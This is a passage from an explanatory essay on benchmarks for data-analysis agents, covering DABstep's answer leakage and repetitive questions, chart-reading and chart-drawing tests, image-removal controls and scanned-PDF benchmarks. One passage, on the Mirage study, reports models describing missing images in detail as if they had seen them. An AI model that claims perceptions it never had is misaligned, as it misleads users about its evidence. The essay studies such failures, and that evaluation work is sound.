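| Manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Documented rules to look up | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Filling in the empty entries raised accuracy by 26 to 36 points on every model. The empty tools themselves raised accuracy by about 15 points for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, but by little or nothing for the two cheaper models. Ye graded these runs against reconstructed answers, which made the scores on the hard tasks a few points too high, but the main difference remained under official grading. Of the two GLM runs Ye submitted to the leaderboard, the one with documented rules scored 51.9% on the hard tasks and the one with the manual in the prompt scored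 18.8%.

Sonnet 5's results are the strongest evidence against treating a DABstep score as a property of the model alone. It scored 23.8% with the entire manual in its prompt, barely better than with no documentation, and 68.4% when it could look up one rule at a time. Depending on which score it saw, a company might conclude that the model can't apply a rulebook or that it usually can.

To see why, Ye read the SQL that the agents submitted. On 97 tasks that require six particular conditions, GPT-5.6 included all six 98% of the time when it could look up the rules and 4% of the time when the manual was in its prompt. This suggests that agents overlook rules in a long prompt, but the evidence is not conclusive, because queries with all six conditions were no more likely to be right than other queries in the same setup. The documented rules also settled points that the manual leaves open, such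 as what an empty list means. Some of their advantage may come from removing this ambiguity, and Ye did not run the additional test that would separate the two effects.

### A small space of questions

The same study shows how repetitive DABstep's questions are. Ye turned the documented rules into two database views, which are stored queries that can be used like tables. Five text patterns, each for a common type of question such as the total fees a merchant paid in a period, matched 176 of the hard tasks, and the views gave the accepted answer to all of them.

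No language model had to interpret those questions or plan an analysis. Yet the 176 tasks are 53% of the hard tasks in the study and 46.6% of all 378 hard tasks in the benchmark, slightly more than DS-STAR solved. This is a serious problem for task validity, because a system can run the views without the analytical ability that was needed to write them.

Repetition can also lower a score. In one family of 30 tasks, the agent has to find the most expensive merchant category or authorization indicator for a payment of a given size. GLM, DeepSeek and Sonnet 5 never got more than three of these right under any condition. Failing the whole family lowers an agent's hard score by about eight points.

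Ye could reconstruct the gold answers because the leaderboard publishes each submission's answer to every task and whether it was officially marked correct. Ye gathered 2,199 submissions, kept the answers marked correct, and accepted an answer as the key for a task if it had at least 75% of the votes. On a GLM run that the leaderboard also graded, Ye's key and the official one gave the same verdict on 95.3% of the tasks. The leak tends to grow as agents improve, because each newly solved task adds a correct answer to the public files.

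Ye did not test whether the models had memorized any answers, but the results give some reason to doubt that memorization explains the scores. On the 176 tasks that the views can answer, GPT-5.6 scored 94.9% with documented rules and 31.8% with the bare schema. A model that had memorized the answers should have done well in both cases.

### What "objective" still means

The scoring is still objective. NVIDIA's agent answered 340 of the hard tasks correctly, and anyone who ran the same scoring code on its answers would get the same total. The dispute is about what the agent had to do to produce those answers. Its score would be the same whether it read an unfamiliar rulebook and worked out a method or called a function that a larger model had already tested.

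Ye's pilot study shows that repeatable grading can be misleading even about the answers themselves. Ye first graded 12 tasks with a home-made program that was stricter about differences in form than DABstep's official scorer. Under this program, agents with the documented rules had a statistically significant advantage, which the official scorer did not support. This is probably because the documented rules include an answer format, while agents without them had to improvise one. In later runs with Sonnet 5, 40.5% of the correct hard answers from agents with the manual in the prompt passed only because the official scorer tolerated differences in form, compared with 10.6% when the agent could look up the rules. The stricter program was as objective as the official scorer, in that its verdicts were exactly repeatable, but it was partly measuring formatting, and Ye would have reported the result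 as a difference in analysis.

### A second benchmark, a similar climb

A more varied set of questions should be harder to prepare for. In March 2026, UC Berkeley EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL released the Data Agent Benchmark, which Ma and colleagues built from their interviews with enterprises. It has 54 questions about 12 datasets. They deliberately damaged the data to imitate the problems they had heard about in the interviews. For example, a book might have the identifier "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, and its publication date might appear only in the middle of a sentence.

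The benchmark's reference agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 55%. Six months later, *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reported 94.67%, the best of 40 entries. Its system trains a separate model to recognize columns and records that play the same role in different databases, such as "buyer_id" and "customer_id", and passes a limited selection of the relevant evidence to the language model. Without this method, the same harness with the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 84.13%. So about 29 of the 39 points came from the newer model and the harness, and about 10 from the method. The code is proprietary, which makes it difficult for others to find out why the method works.

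Repetition is a less likely explanation for this rise. The validation rules also barred gold answers and benchmark-specific cues from the system's inputs. One dataset contains patents with dates such as "March the 18th, 2019", and all three agents in Ma and colleagues' main experiment failed every question about it. The 12 datasets have equal weight, so an agent that failed all the patent questions could score at most 91.7%. Torres and Mills's system scored higher, so it must have answered some of them correctly. But the equal weights also make the exact total sensitive to individual answers, because a single question from the smallest dataset is worth about four points.

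Ma and colleagues have since expanded the benchmark to 104 questions by adding five datasets. GPT-5.5, the best agent in their main experiment, scored 57% overall. Its scores by dataset average about 63% on the original 12 datasets and 45% on the five new ones. Designers can restore some difficulty by adding new material while keeping short answers.

Removing both the database descriptions and the hints about damaged data lowered accuracy here by only two to five points, so this extra information mattered much less than in Ye's experiment. Most wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code. Both benchmarks require short answers about tables, but DABstep mostly tests finding and applying documented rules, while the Data Agent Benchmark puts more weight on cleaning and combining data. A high score on one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and Ma and colleagues warn that accuracy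 even on their own benchmark does not imply that an agent is ready for deployment.

### Where the agents have improved

Part of the rise in scores comes from a large improvement in the models. Given only the schema, GPT-5.6 solved 37% of the hard tasks in Ye's study, more than twice the share that o4-mini solved at launch with the manual. Ye's grading was lenient by a few points, which is too little to change that comparison. Claude Code also scored 66.93% without a library of prepared functions. These gains are useful to a merchant who needs a correct fee total. The cheap, fast agents that NVIDIA and MotherDuck built would also be useful if the merchant asks much the same questions every month.

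The improvement is smaller on questions that go beyond the stored rules. When the models could look up documented rules, their accuracy on the 176 tasks that Ye's views can answer ranged from 60.8% for GLM to 94.9% for GPT-5.6. Another 148 hard tasks use the same rules but add a hypothetical change or a search for the best option. The four models scored between 45.9% and 60.1% on these, and GPT-5.6, at 56.1%, did worse than Sonnet 5. These tasks include the what-if questions about category codes and are the closest DABstep comes to advice.

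## Reading and drawing charts

The agents that raised DABstep's scores worked only with text and tables, so their results don't measure how well they handle charts. Analysts read other people's charts, such as a dashboard of monthly costs. They also draw their own, both to explore data as they work and to support findings in a report.

DABstep leaves out all three, for different reasons. Reading a chart requires an image among the inputs. Drawing a chart to explore data requires only a table and a harness that returns the image to the model. A chart drawn for a reader is part of the output, so a benchmark that accepts only factoid answers excludes it even if it allows images. An agent can also have one of these abilities without another, since it may read charts well but never draw one unprompted.

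### Four data sets with the same statistics

The usual example of why analysts draw their data comes from the statistician Francis Anscombe, who published four small data sets in 1973. Each has 11 pairs of numbers, x and y. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. Three of the sets share their x values:

| x | y in set I | y in set II | y in set III |
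|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 3.10 | 5.39 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
| 6 | 7.24 | 6.13 | 6.08 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 7.26 | 6.42 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 8.14 | 6.77 |
| 9 | 8.81 | 8.77 | 7.11 |
| 10 | 8.04 | 9.14 | 7.46 |
| 11 | 8.33 | 9.26 | 7.81 |
| 12 | 10.84 | 9.13 | 8.15 |
| 13 | 7.58 | 8.74 | 12.74 |
| 14 | 9.96 | 8.10 | 8.84 |

On a chart, the points in set I scatter loosely around a rising line. Set II forms a smooth arch that peaks at x = 11. In set III, ten points lie almost exactly on a line flatter than the fitted one, and a single point at x = 13 is far above it. Set IV has ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19, which alone determines the slope.

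Suppose a benchmark asks for the correlation between x and y in each of the four sets in Anscombe's quartet, rounded to two decimals. The gold answer is 0.82 for every set, so an agent can get all four right without noticing that they differ. Missing the difference can lead to bad predictions. The fitted line predicts y = 10.5 at x = 15 in every set, but in set II y falls after x = 11, and continuing the curve gives about 7.2.

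An agent could find this without a chart. With 11 rows, it could see the fall in the sorted table or compute how far each point lies from the line. But DABstep's 138,000 payments are too many to read through, and a statistical check helps only an agent that already suspects something, whereas a chart can reveal a pattern that nobody was testing for.

### Agents that can use charts but seldom draw them

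*Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents benefit from drawing charts for themselves. The researchers, from Tencent and Renmin University, built a 200-task benchmark called ProbeBench from InsightBench, an existing collection of company tables with open-ended questions and known findings. The agent gets a table, a description of it and a question, and replies in words. A judge model scores the reply from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a hidden target finding.

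Each model attempted the tasks under four conditions, with the same starting information and the same limit on steps:

| Condition | What the agent could use |
|---|---|
| No tools | Only the question, the description, the column names and the first three rows |
| Text only | Code and its printed output, with plotting forbidden |
| Charts only | Code and the images it drew, with printed output hidden |
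| Free choice | Code, printed output and images |

Scores fell sharply without tools, so the agents needed the data to answer. Agents that could see only their own plots scored slightly higher than text-only agents, which could read exact numbers.

Given a free choice, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Score | Tasks with text only | Tasks with text and charts | Tokens per task |
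|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.2 | 143 | 57 | 30,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.2 | 102 | 98 | 18,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6 | 198 | 2 | 6,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.2 | 198 | 2 | 6,800 |

No model relied on charts alone, and the two GPT-5.6 models each drew them in only 2 of 200 tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that chart use depends on a model's habits and does not track its score. The other two models, DeepSeek and Sonnet 5, drew more charts and scored higher, but they also used roughly three to five times as many tokens, and DeepSeek beat Sonnet 5 with fewer charts. With only four models, we can't separate the effect of the charts from the effect of working longer.

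Splitting the tasks by type gives a clearer result. Agents did better with charts on changes over time, pattern recognition and anomalies, and better with text on looking up numbers, locating information and checking conditions. Agents that could choose between the two did not reliably get the benefits of both, because they often stayed with text on the questions where charts helped most.

In the charts-only condition, an agent could compute an average in code, write it into the chart's title and read it there, so the condition was probably not purely visual. Some of the strong result for charts may come from text inside the images, although this would not explain why charts did better on anomalies and trends in particular.

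### Whether little is lost if text does as well

Defenders of text-only benchmarks can draw a good argument from ProbeBench. If an agent gets the same average score from printed numbers as from plots, then leaving out images saves effort and loses almost nothing.

For DABstep's own questions, this is probably right. Most of them require an agent to look up values and check conditions in the fee rules, and ProbeBench's text-only agents did better on such work. Letting agents see plots would probably not change DABstep's scores much.

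But the average depends on the mix of tasks. If charts raise scores by four points on half the tasks and lower them by four on the other half, the average difference is zero, even though a company whose analysts do only the first kind of task would lose four points by giving up charts. The finance manager's question about why payment costs rose in March concerns a change over time, and fraud work routinely involves looking for anomalies. She can learn little from a text-only benchmark of lookups about how well an agent analyzes changes over time or finds anomalies.

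ProbeBench may also understate the value of charts because every task comes with a question that somebody has already answered. Anscombe's example concerns an earlier stage, when the analyst doesn't know whether to look for a curve, an outlier or nothing at all. However, text may be a better substitute for charts for an agent than for a person, because an agent can run dozens of statistical checks in the time a person takes to draw one plot. The gaps on trends and anomalies suggest that agents don't yet run enough of these checks unprompted to compensate for the lack of charts.

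*DSAEval* (2026), from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, measures this more directly. It has 641 data-science problems on 285 datasets. Agents write code in a notebook, and judge models score their reasoning, code and results. The researchers ran three models twice, once with the images their code produced and once with text output only. The table shows the scores without images, then with them. For comparison, the best model in the full evaluation averaged 8.16.

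| Type of task | Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5-nano | Grok-4.1-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 5.42 → 5.62 | 7.07 → 7.32 | 7.37 → 7.52 |
| Exploratory data analysis | 5.27 → 5.58 | 7.08 → 7.43 | 7.36 → 7.57 |
| Patterns and anomalies | 3.97 → 4.17 | 6.07 → 6.41 | 6.33 → 6.64 |
| Computer vision | 4.07 → 4.53 | 5.53 → 5.88 | 6.02 → 6.39 |

All twelve scores rose, by between 2.04% and 11.30%. The largest gain is only 0.46 points, and it comes from computer vision, where the data can be images, so the benefit may not involve charts. Of the twelve 90% confidence intervals for the gains, only two lie clearly above zero, both for GPT-5-nano. Eight begin at zero after rounding, and two extend below it. Twelve gains in the same direction are unlikely to be pure noise, but the benefit appears small.

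Results from three small or cheap models are also weak evidence about stronger ones, which may read their plots better or need them less. In *DSAEval*, 60% of the score comes from reasoning and code, so a chart that changed only the conclusion could affect at most the other 40%.

In both experiments, the agent draws charts from a table it already has. If text works nearly as well there, that is because the agent can read the numbers behind the chart as text.

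### Charts for a reader

A chart in a report must make a finding clear to readers who haven't seen the data. An agent can do the rest of a report well and neglect the charts. On DAComp, a benchmark of analytical reports that Wang and colleagues also used, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.83 for readability but only 7.66 for visualization.

Some of this is habit. Wang and colleagues had an agent compare runs that favored text with runs that favored charts and write general advice for other agents to consult. The advice included using a sentence or small table for a few exact values, using a chart only if it makes a pattern or trend easier to see, and checking a chart's values, units and axes against the source table before presenting it. With this advice and no change to the model, Luna's visualization score rose to 27.61.

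### Reading charts that other people made

An analyst who receives a chart without its data has to read the values from the picture, and so does an agent.

CharXiv, which contains 2,323 charts from scientific preprints, has been a standard test of chart reading for several years. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the public validation set has 1,000 charts, each with four descriptive questions about basic elements and one reasoning question. A program grades the reasoning answers by exact match, and a judge model grades the descriptive answers against a rubric.

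Recent models have little room left to improve on the original CharXiv. The data company Mercor lists four 2026 models that score between 92.1% and 94.6% on it, led by GPT-5.5. On Mercor's held-out extension, the same four score between 82.7% and 82.9%. The drop of 9 to 12 points might mean that developers have tuned their models to the public questions, or that the new questions are harder. The best model on the extension, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, scores 86.4%.

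Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a harder test called Chartography instead. The data company Surge AI had professionals write the test's 100 tasks about charts they use at work, such as survival curves for oncologists and candlestick charts for financial traders. An agent may have to estimate an unlabeled value or trace one of several overlapping lines. The best model at launch scored 45%.

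Anthropic tested its models both with the image alone and with tools, which included a program for cropping the image and a computer on which to run code:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

Tools at least doubled every score and shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 13 points to about 3. An agent with tools can enlarge a crowded part of the chart or analyze the image with code instead of estimating a value by eye. Tools have much less room to improve scores on CharXiv. Fable 5 scored 88.9% on its reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that compiles benchmark results.

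Models have also improved at reading charts without tools. On an undated Surge AI leaderboard for Chartography, Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. The models probably had no tools, since Fable 5.1's score of 46.2% on the leaderboard is close to the result Anthropic reports for it without them. The best models are therefore no longer generally weak at reading charts, though specialized charts remain difficult unless the agent can manipulate the image.

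Chartography also shows how to grade a value that nobody can read exactly. Experts set an acceptable range for each chart when the designers write the task. A program can then check whether an answer falls within that range, so grading takes no expert time. A fixed tolerance like DABstep's would be too strict for a contour map and perhaps too lax for a chart with fine gridlines.

### Dashboards that respond to clicks

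Many business charts are on interactive dashboards, where the reader has to choose a region from a menu or open another tab before the relevant chart appears. *DashboardQA* (Kartha, Masry and colleagues, 2026) contains 292 tasks, with a total of 405 questions, about 112 public dashboards. An agent moves the mouse, clicks and types in a web browser, taking at most 25 steps. The grader accepts numbers within 5% of the gold answer.

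The researchers tested most of the proprietary agents with screenshots alone and again with screenshots plus an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen.

| Agent | Screenshots only | With accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86% | 38.69% |
| GPT-4o | 11.50% | 22.94% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 22.69% | 18.50% |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 33.09% | Not tested |

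These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that specializes in finding the right place to click, nearly tripled GPT-4o's score. This suggests that GPT-4o often failed because it couldn't operate the dashboard, regardless of how well it could read the charts. Kartha and colleagues counted 134 errors for Gemini, of which 66 involved navigation controls.

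A low score on *DashboardQA* doesn't show whether an agent misread a line or never managed to display it. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Using menus is part of an analyst's work with dashboards, but it is irrelevant to a claim about chart reading. Questions that required several dashboards were the hardest, and no agent answered more than 15.22% of them correctly.

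Such tasks also take a lot of work to write. Two people reviewed every question, and they had to revise or settle about a quarter of the answers after disagreeing. Designers who exclude images avoid this work and the need to run a browser.

### Running the questions without the image

A high score on a visual benchmark can be misleading because the model may be able to answer without the image, using facts learned in training or clues in the question's wording. Researchers can check for this by running the same questions without the image and comparing the scores. ProbeBench's no-tools condition had a similar purpose for tables.

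In *See or Recall*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied this control to GPT-4o on three sets of chart questions. One question in VLAT, a test of how well people read charts, is about a line chart of oil prices in 2015. Without the chart, a GPT-4 model still picked the correct range, $37.04 to $60.95, by recalling the year's oil prices from its training, and it explained that prices had fluctuated because of oversupply and weak demand.

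| Set of questions | Number of questions | Right with the chart | Right only with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 53 | 67.9% | 35.8% |
| VILA | 1,103 | 67.8% | 21.2% |
| ChartQA | 1,250 | 84.5% | 68.5% |

Accuracy was almost the same on VLAT and VILA, but of the questions GPT-4o got right, it could answer about half on VLAT and more than two thirds on VILA without the chart. On ChartQA, the share was about a fifth. One likely reason is that ChartQA requires a typed answer, while VLAT and VILA are multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. The factoid format is an advantage here because a model is unlikely to guess an exact number.

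The problem persists in newer models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, none specifically about charts. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they often described the missing images in detail, as if they had seen them.

That percentage overstates how much the models inferred from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain that result, so the questions must have contained clues to their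 answers.

How much the image helps varies widely by subject. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models on ten kinds of images, including documents, scans and video frames. At least one model answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. Seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the subject, so a benchmark that mixes subjects needs a separate control for each.

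The wording of the control also matters. In *Mirage*, GPT-5.1 did worse on most categories when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. An evaluator who uses such a prompt will tend to underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports a similar control on 727 chart questions, in which models were told that there was no image. Seven models lost 10 to 26 points, but they still scored 78% to 92% on questions about the function of a chart's parts, and they might have done even better without the warning.

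Designers can delete the questions that models answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models got right this way, which left only about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. This filter also deletes many questions that do require the image, because on a question with five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right 49% of the time. With images, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the remaining microscopy questions correctly, below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the filter kept a disproportionate number of questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

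Li and colleagues have a better solution for charts: a program that writes questions like VLAT's but fills the charts with random data, so that a model can't recall the answer. DABstep's designers could do the same with little effort. Its merchants and fees are invented, so no model could know from general knowledge what Belles_cookbook_store paid in March. If the designers drew the monthly fees as a chart and withheld the table, an agent would have to read the chart to answer, and a program could still check the number.

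## PDFs, scans and page layout

DABstep's agents also don't have to read the documents an analyst would, because Egg and colleagues condensed the payment industry's long handbooks into a short Markdown manual. An analyst using the handbooks would have to find the page that covers the merchant's case, read the fee from a printed table and check that no later edition has changed it. The agents do none of this, and Egg and colleagues have already chosen which rules matter.

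The agent still has to combine the rules' conditions and match them to the payments. This is hard, and agents in Ye's experiments often left conditions out even with the full manual in the prompt.

Several newer benchmarks keep documents as PDFs but still ask for short answers, so their results give some idea of how well agents do the work that DABstep removed.

### How a page turns into text

A PDF describes what a page looks like. A file from a word processor usually lists characters and the coordinates at which to draw them, while one from a scanner may hold only a picture. Many models can take a page as an image, but agents often use a parser, a program that converts pages into text, and each step of the conversion can lose information.

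To read a scan, a parser first has to recognize each character from its shape. A wrong letter is often harmless because the rest of the word shows what it should be, but a wrong digit produces another plausible number. The US Treasury's accounts for 1945 include the figure 6,679,298,407.45, in which the 8 is so faint that it looks like a 6. Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) had ten agents look up this figure three times each in *TreasuryQA Bench*, and 16 of the 30 attempts returned it with a 6 in place of the 8.

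The parser then puts the text in reading order. On a two-column page, reading straight across joins halves of unrelated sentences. Tables are harder because the page shows their structure only through alignment and ruled lines. The parser has to infer which row and column each number belongs to, and one missing cell can shift the rest of a row under the wrong headings.

Marks that aren't text, such as a tick in a box, a stamp or a line through a deleted clause, may disappear when a page is converted to text, and many parsers leave out charts and pictures. A raised footnote marker can lose its link to the note or merge with the number beside it, so that 4.5 with footnote 1 becomes 4.51.

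Parsers differ most on these marks. In *ParseBench-2* (2026), the open-weight parser MinerU2.5-Pro scores 94.6 on headings but 13.6 on strikethrough, while LlamaParse's Agentic Plus mode scores 97.1 and 94.5. With MinerU2.5-Pro, a crossed-out fee in a contract could easily look as if it still applied.

### A correct calculation with the wrong rate

Suppose a handbook contains this invented fee table, with two levels of headings:

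| | Consumer cards | | Business cards | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region** | **Credit** | **Debit** | **Credit** | **Debit** |
| Domestic | 0.30% | 0.20% | 1.50% | 1.20% |
| Cross-border | 0.90% | 0.60% | 1.90% | 1.60% |

A standard Markdown table has one heading row and no merged cells, so a simple parser might keep only the lower headings:

| Region | Credit | Debit | Credit | Debit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
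| Domestic | 0.30% | 0.20% | 1.50% | 1.20% |
| Cross-border | 0.90% | 0.60% | 1.90% | 1.60% |

The question is what a merchant would pay on €200,000 of domestic payments with business credit cards. The correct answer is €200,000 × 1.50% = €3,000. An agent saves the flattened table as a file and loads it with pandas, a Python library for tables. Pandas renames duplicate column names, so one column is named "Credit" and the other "Credit.1". The agent selects "Credit", finds 0.30% and answers €600.

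The code runs and the arithmetic is right, but a grader marks the answer wrong, just as it would if the agent had confused business cards with consumer cards. A careful agent might notice the duplicate heading and go back to the page, but only if the benchmark still provides it.

### MADQA: questions about 800 real documents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark from the data company Snowflake and several research partners. It has 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs (18,619 pages) from the public archive DocumentCloud. The documents include tax filings, arrest reports, restaurant menus and yearbooks.

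People wrote all the questions, which took more than 1,200 hours of annotation. Each question needed a unique answer in the collection and could not reveal where the answer was, so the guidelines ruled out questions like "What is the email on page 4?" The writers also recorded the smallest set of pages that proves the answer. To select the writers, the researchers had 20 candidates annotate the same documents. They gave GPT-5 the pages each candidate had marked, checked by hand any question the model got wrong, and kept only the candidates with no errors.

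The researchers report that 58% of the questions benefit from understanding layout, tables or visual marks. To get this figure, they showed Gemini 3 Flash each question with its answer and pages, and asked it which kinds of reading would help. A detailed breakdown, which puts the total at 57.2%, shows what each question mainly calls for:

| Main source of the answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
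| Running text | 42.8% |
| A form with labelled fields | 28.8% |
| A table | 21.0% |
| Handwriting, ticks, stamps, charts or pictures | 6.7% |
| Position on the page | 0.7% |

Most of the 58% therefore comes from forms and tables, and a good parser can preserve much of their structure. One agent in the study worked from PDFs converted to Markdown and still answered 72.6% of the test questions correctly, far more than the share that depends on running text alone. The paper calls such conversion a viable alternative, with some potential loss of information. Snowflake's summary for a general audience, *Accuracy at What Cost?*, goes too far when it states that systems relying only on text extraction cannot solve the questions in the 58%.

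That loss makes a minority of questions unanswerable. One asks which state scored highest for policies and programs in a 2015 ranking of how well states serve cyclists. The answer is Minnesota, but the document shows the score only as a shade of blue.

The researchers also had people answer the 500 test questions with the same keyword search engine that most of the agents used. The people and the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%, but on 107 of the questions only one of the two was right. People found the answer with their first query about half the time, compared with 12% for Gemini. In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) estimate that agents are five times less efficient than people.

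On the questions that only Gemini got right, 64% of people's failures came from misunderstanding the right page, which the researchers attribute to tiredness. Such mistakes almost disappeared when people were given the right pages instead of having to search for them, and their score rose to 99.4%. The agents' main problem was finding the right page. Of 3,273 errors by agents using the search engine, 59% came from citing the wrong document or the wrong page of the right document, and 29% from misunderstanding the right page. DABstep tests very little of this because it has only one short manual.

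### OfficeQA Pro: separating search, parsing and calculation

OfficeQA Pro, from Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins. Issues from before 1996 are scans. The benchmark's questions require more calculation than MADQA's. For one, the agent must fit a straight line to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942 and give the slope and intercept. A program grades the answers and by default allows no numerical error.

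In *OfficeQA Pro*, Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) ran each agent with all the files and again with only the pages that contain the evidence. They also compared the original PDFs with text from Databricks' own parser.

| Agent's model | All files, PDF | All files, parsed | Right pages, PDF | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
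| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

Providing the right pages raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points, and parsing all the files raised it by 6 to 20. For GPT-5.4, parsing all the files helped slightly more than providing the right pages, probably because an agent can search parsed text as well as read it. Even with the right pages parsed, the best agent failed a third of the questions. Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, mistakes that a text-only benchmark can also catch.

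The table may understate the value of parsing. The designers dropped questions that two earlier agents both answered correctly from parsed text, so they probably removed questions that were hard only because of a poor scan.

On 30 questions from the wider OfficeQA set, three people who had helped write the benchmark averaged 51.1% when given the right pages, compared with 71.1% for the agents. The people confused figures with similar names, answered in the wrong units and made typing errors. The contrast with the 99.4% on MADQA suggests that people can read the pages easily but find it hard to complete the calculations without mistakes.

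Only about four of OfficeQA Pro's 133 questions (3%) need a chart or other figure. Agents struggled with these questions because the parser left figures out of its text. An agent that can't read charts at all would lose only about three points, so the benchmark barely measures chart reading, although it does restore scans and tables to the test.

The benchmark does test whether agents notice a superseded figure. The September 2013 Bulletin gives values for US liabilities to foreigners in March, May and June 2013, and the December issue revises them. Both sets are official, so a question about June would have two defensible answers. The benchmark therefore instructs agents to use the latest figure unless the question specifies otherwise, but they often stop at the first plausible number anyway. The rule makes the answer checkable, but it also means agents don't have to decide which figure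 suits the purpose. An analyst studying what officials knew in September 2013, for example, would want the earlier one.

### Newer models on older scans

Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a second version, with 90 questions about roughly 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Some early volumes have foldout tables and print "Treasury" with a long s that looks like an f. Each question draws on an average of 6.7 documents, and 7% of the questions need a chart or figure.

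Four strong models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% in Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard harnesses. The same models averaged 52.8% in Genie, Databricks' own agent, which works from a parsed corpus. Genie differs from the other harnesses in more than parsing, so this gain is weaker evidence about parsing than the controlled comparison in the first version. A university team achieved the best result, 63.3%, in a competition held by Databricks.

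Tambi and colleagues used the same archive for TreasuryQA Bench in October 2026, but withheld the parsed text. Agents had to find each volume in a copy of Dropbox and read it with their own tools or with an online parser from the company Reducto. The table shows four of the ten agents, with scores on 26 tasks with clear scans, 24 with blurry ones and 20 with very blurry ones:

| Agent's model | All tasks | Clear | Blurry | Very blurry |
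|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 62% | 72% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0% | 55% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4% | 73% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54% | 54% | 12% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did best on clear scans but fell far behind Opus on very blurry ones. Each group had so few tasks that the lead on clear scans could be chance, but the drop on blurry ones is large. A company with an archive of poor scans could choose the wrong model if it relied on a text-only benchmark.

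Misread digits caused 36% of all failures. They affected 7% of the answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. An agent can often catch such errors because the rows of an account should add up to the printed total. In the 1945 example, three separate calculations show that the digit is an 8. But in 30 of the failed attempts, agents found evidence for the correct number and still submitted the one printed on the page. An analyst should investigate a discrepancy like that, and DABstep's clean text gives agents little chance to show whether they would.

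### Short answers from visual documents

Like GAIA, all of these benchmarks use questions with short, definite answers, so designers can include scans, forms and printed tables and still be able to check the answers.

The type of answer may still require a different grader. MADQA, whose answers include names and lists, switched from a string-similarity measure to a judge model because 35% of the answers the measure scored zero were correct. Tambi and colleagues found a judge model too lenient for their exact figures. It passed 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off, so they used a program that checks whether a number falls within a narrow range.

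However, providing PDFs doesn't guarantee that a benchmark tests vision. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report that all of their agents relied on parsing tools and none used the model's own ability to read a page. In TreasuryQA Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol never looked at a page image and still succeeded in half of its attempts. A designer who wants to measure visual reasoning needs questions that agents can't answer from extracted text, like the one about the shade of blue.

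### What the documents cost

Parsing is the largest complication. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran the same three models on text from three parsers, and average accuracy was 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with unstructured.io. Databricks sells the parser that scored highest, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on the parser. Parsing can also make a question impossible to answer. Tambi and colleagues checked seven OfficeQA Pro questions and found one whose gold answer an agent could not reach from the parsed text. They also have interests of their own, since they work for the company that built the Dropbox copy and released the benchmark together with Reducto.

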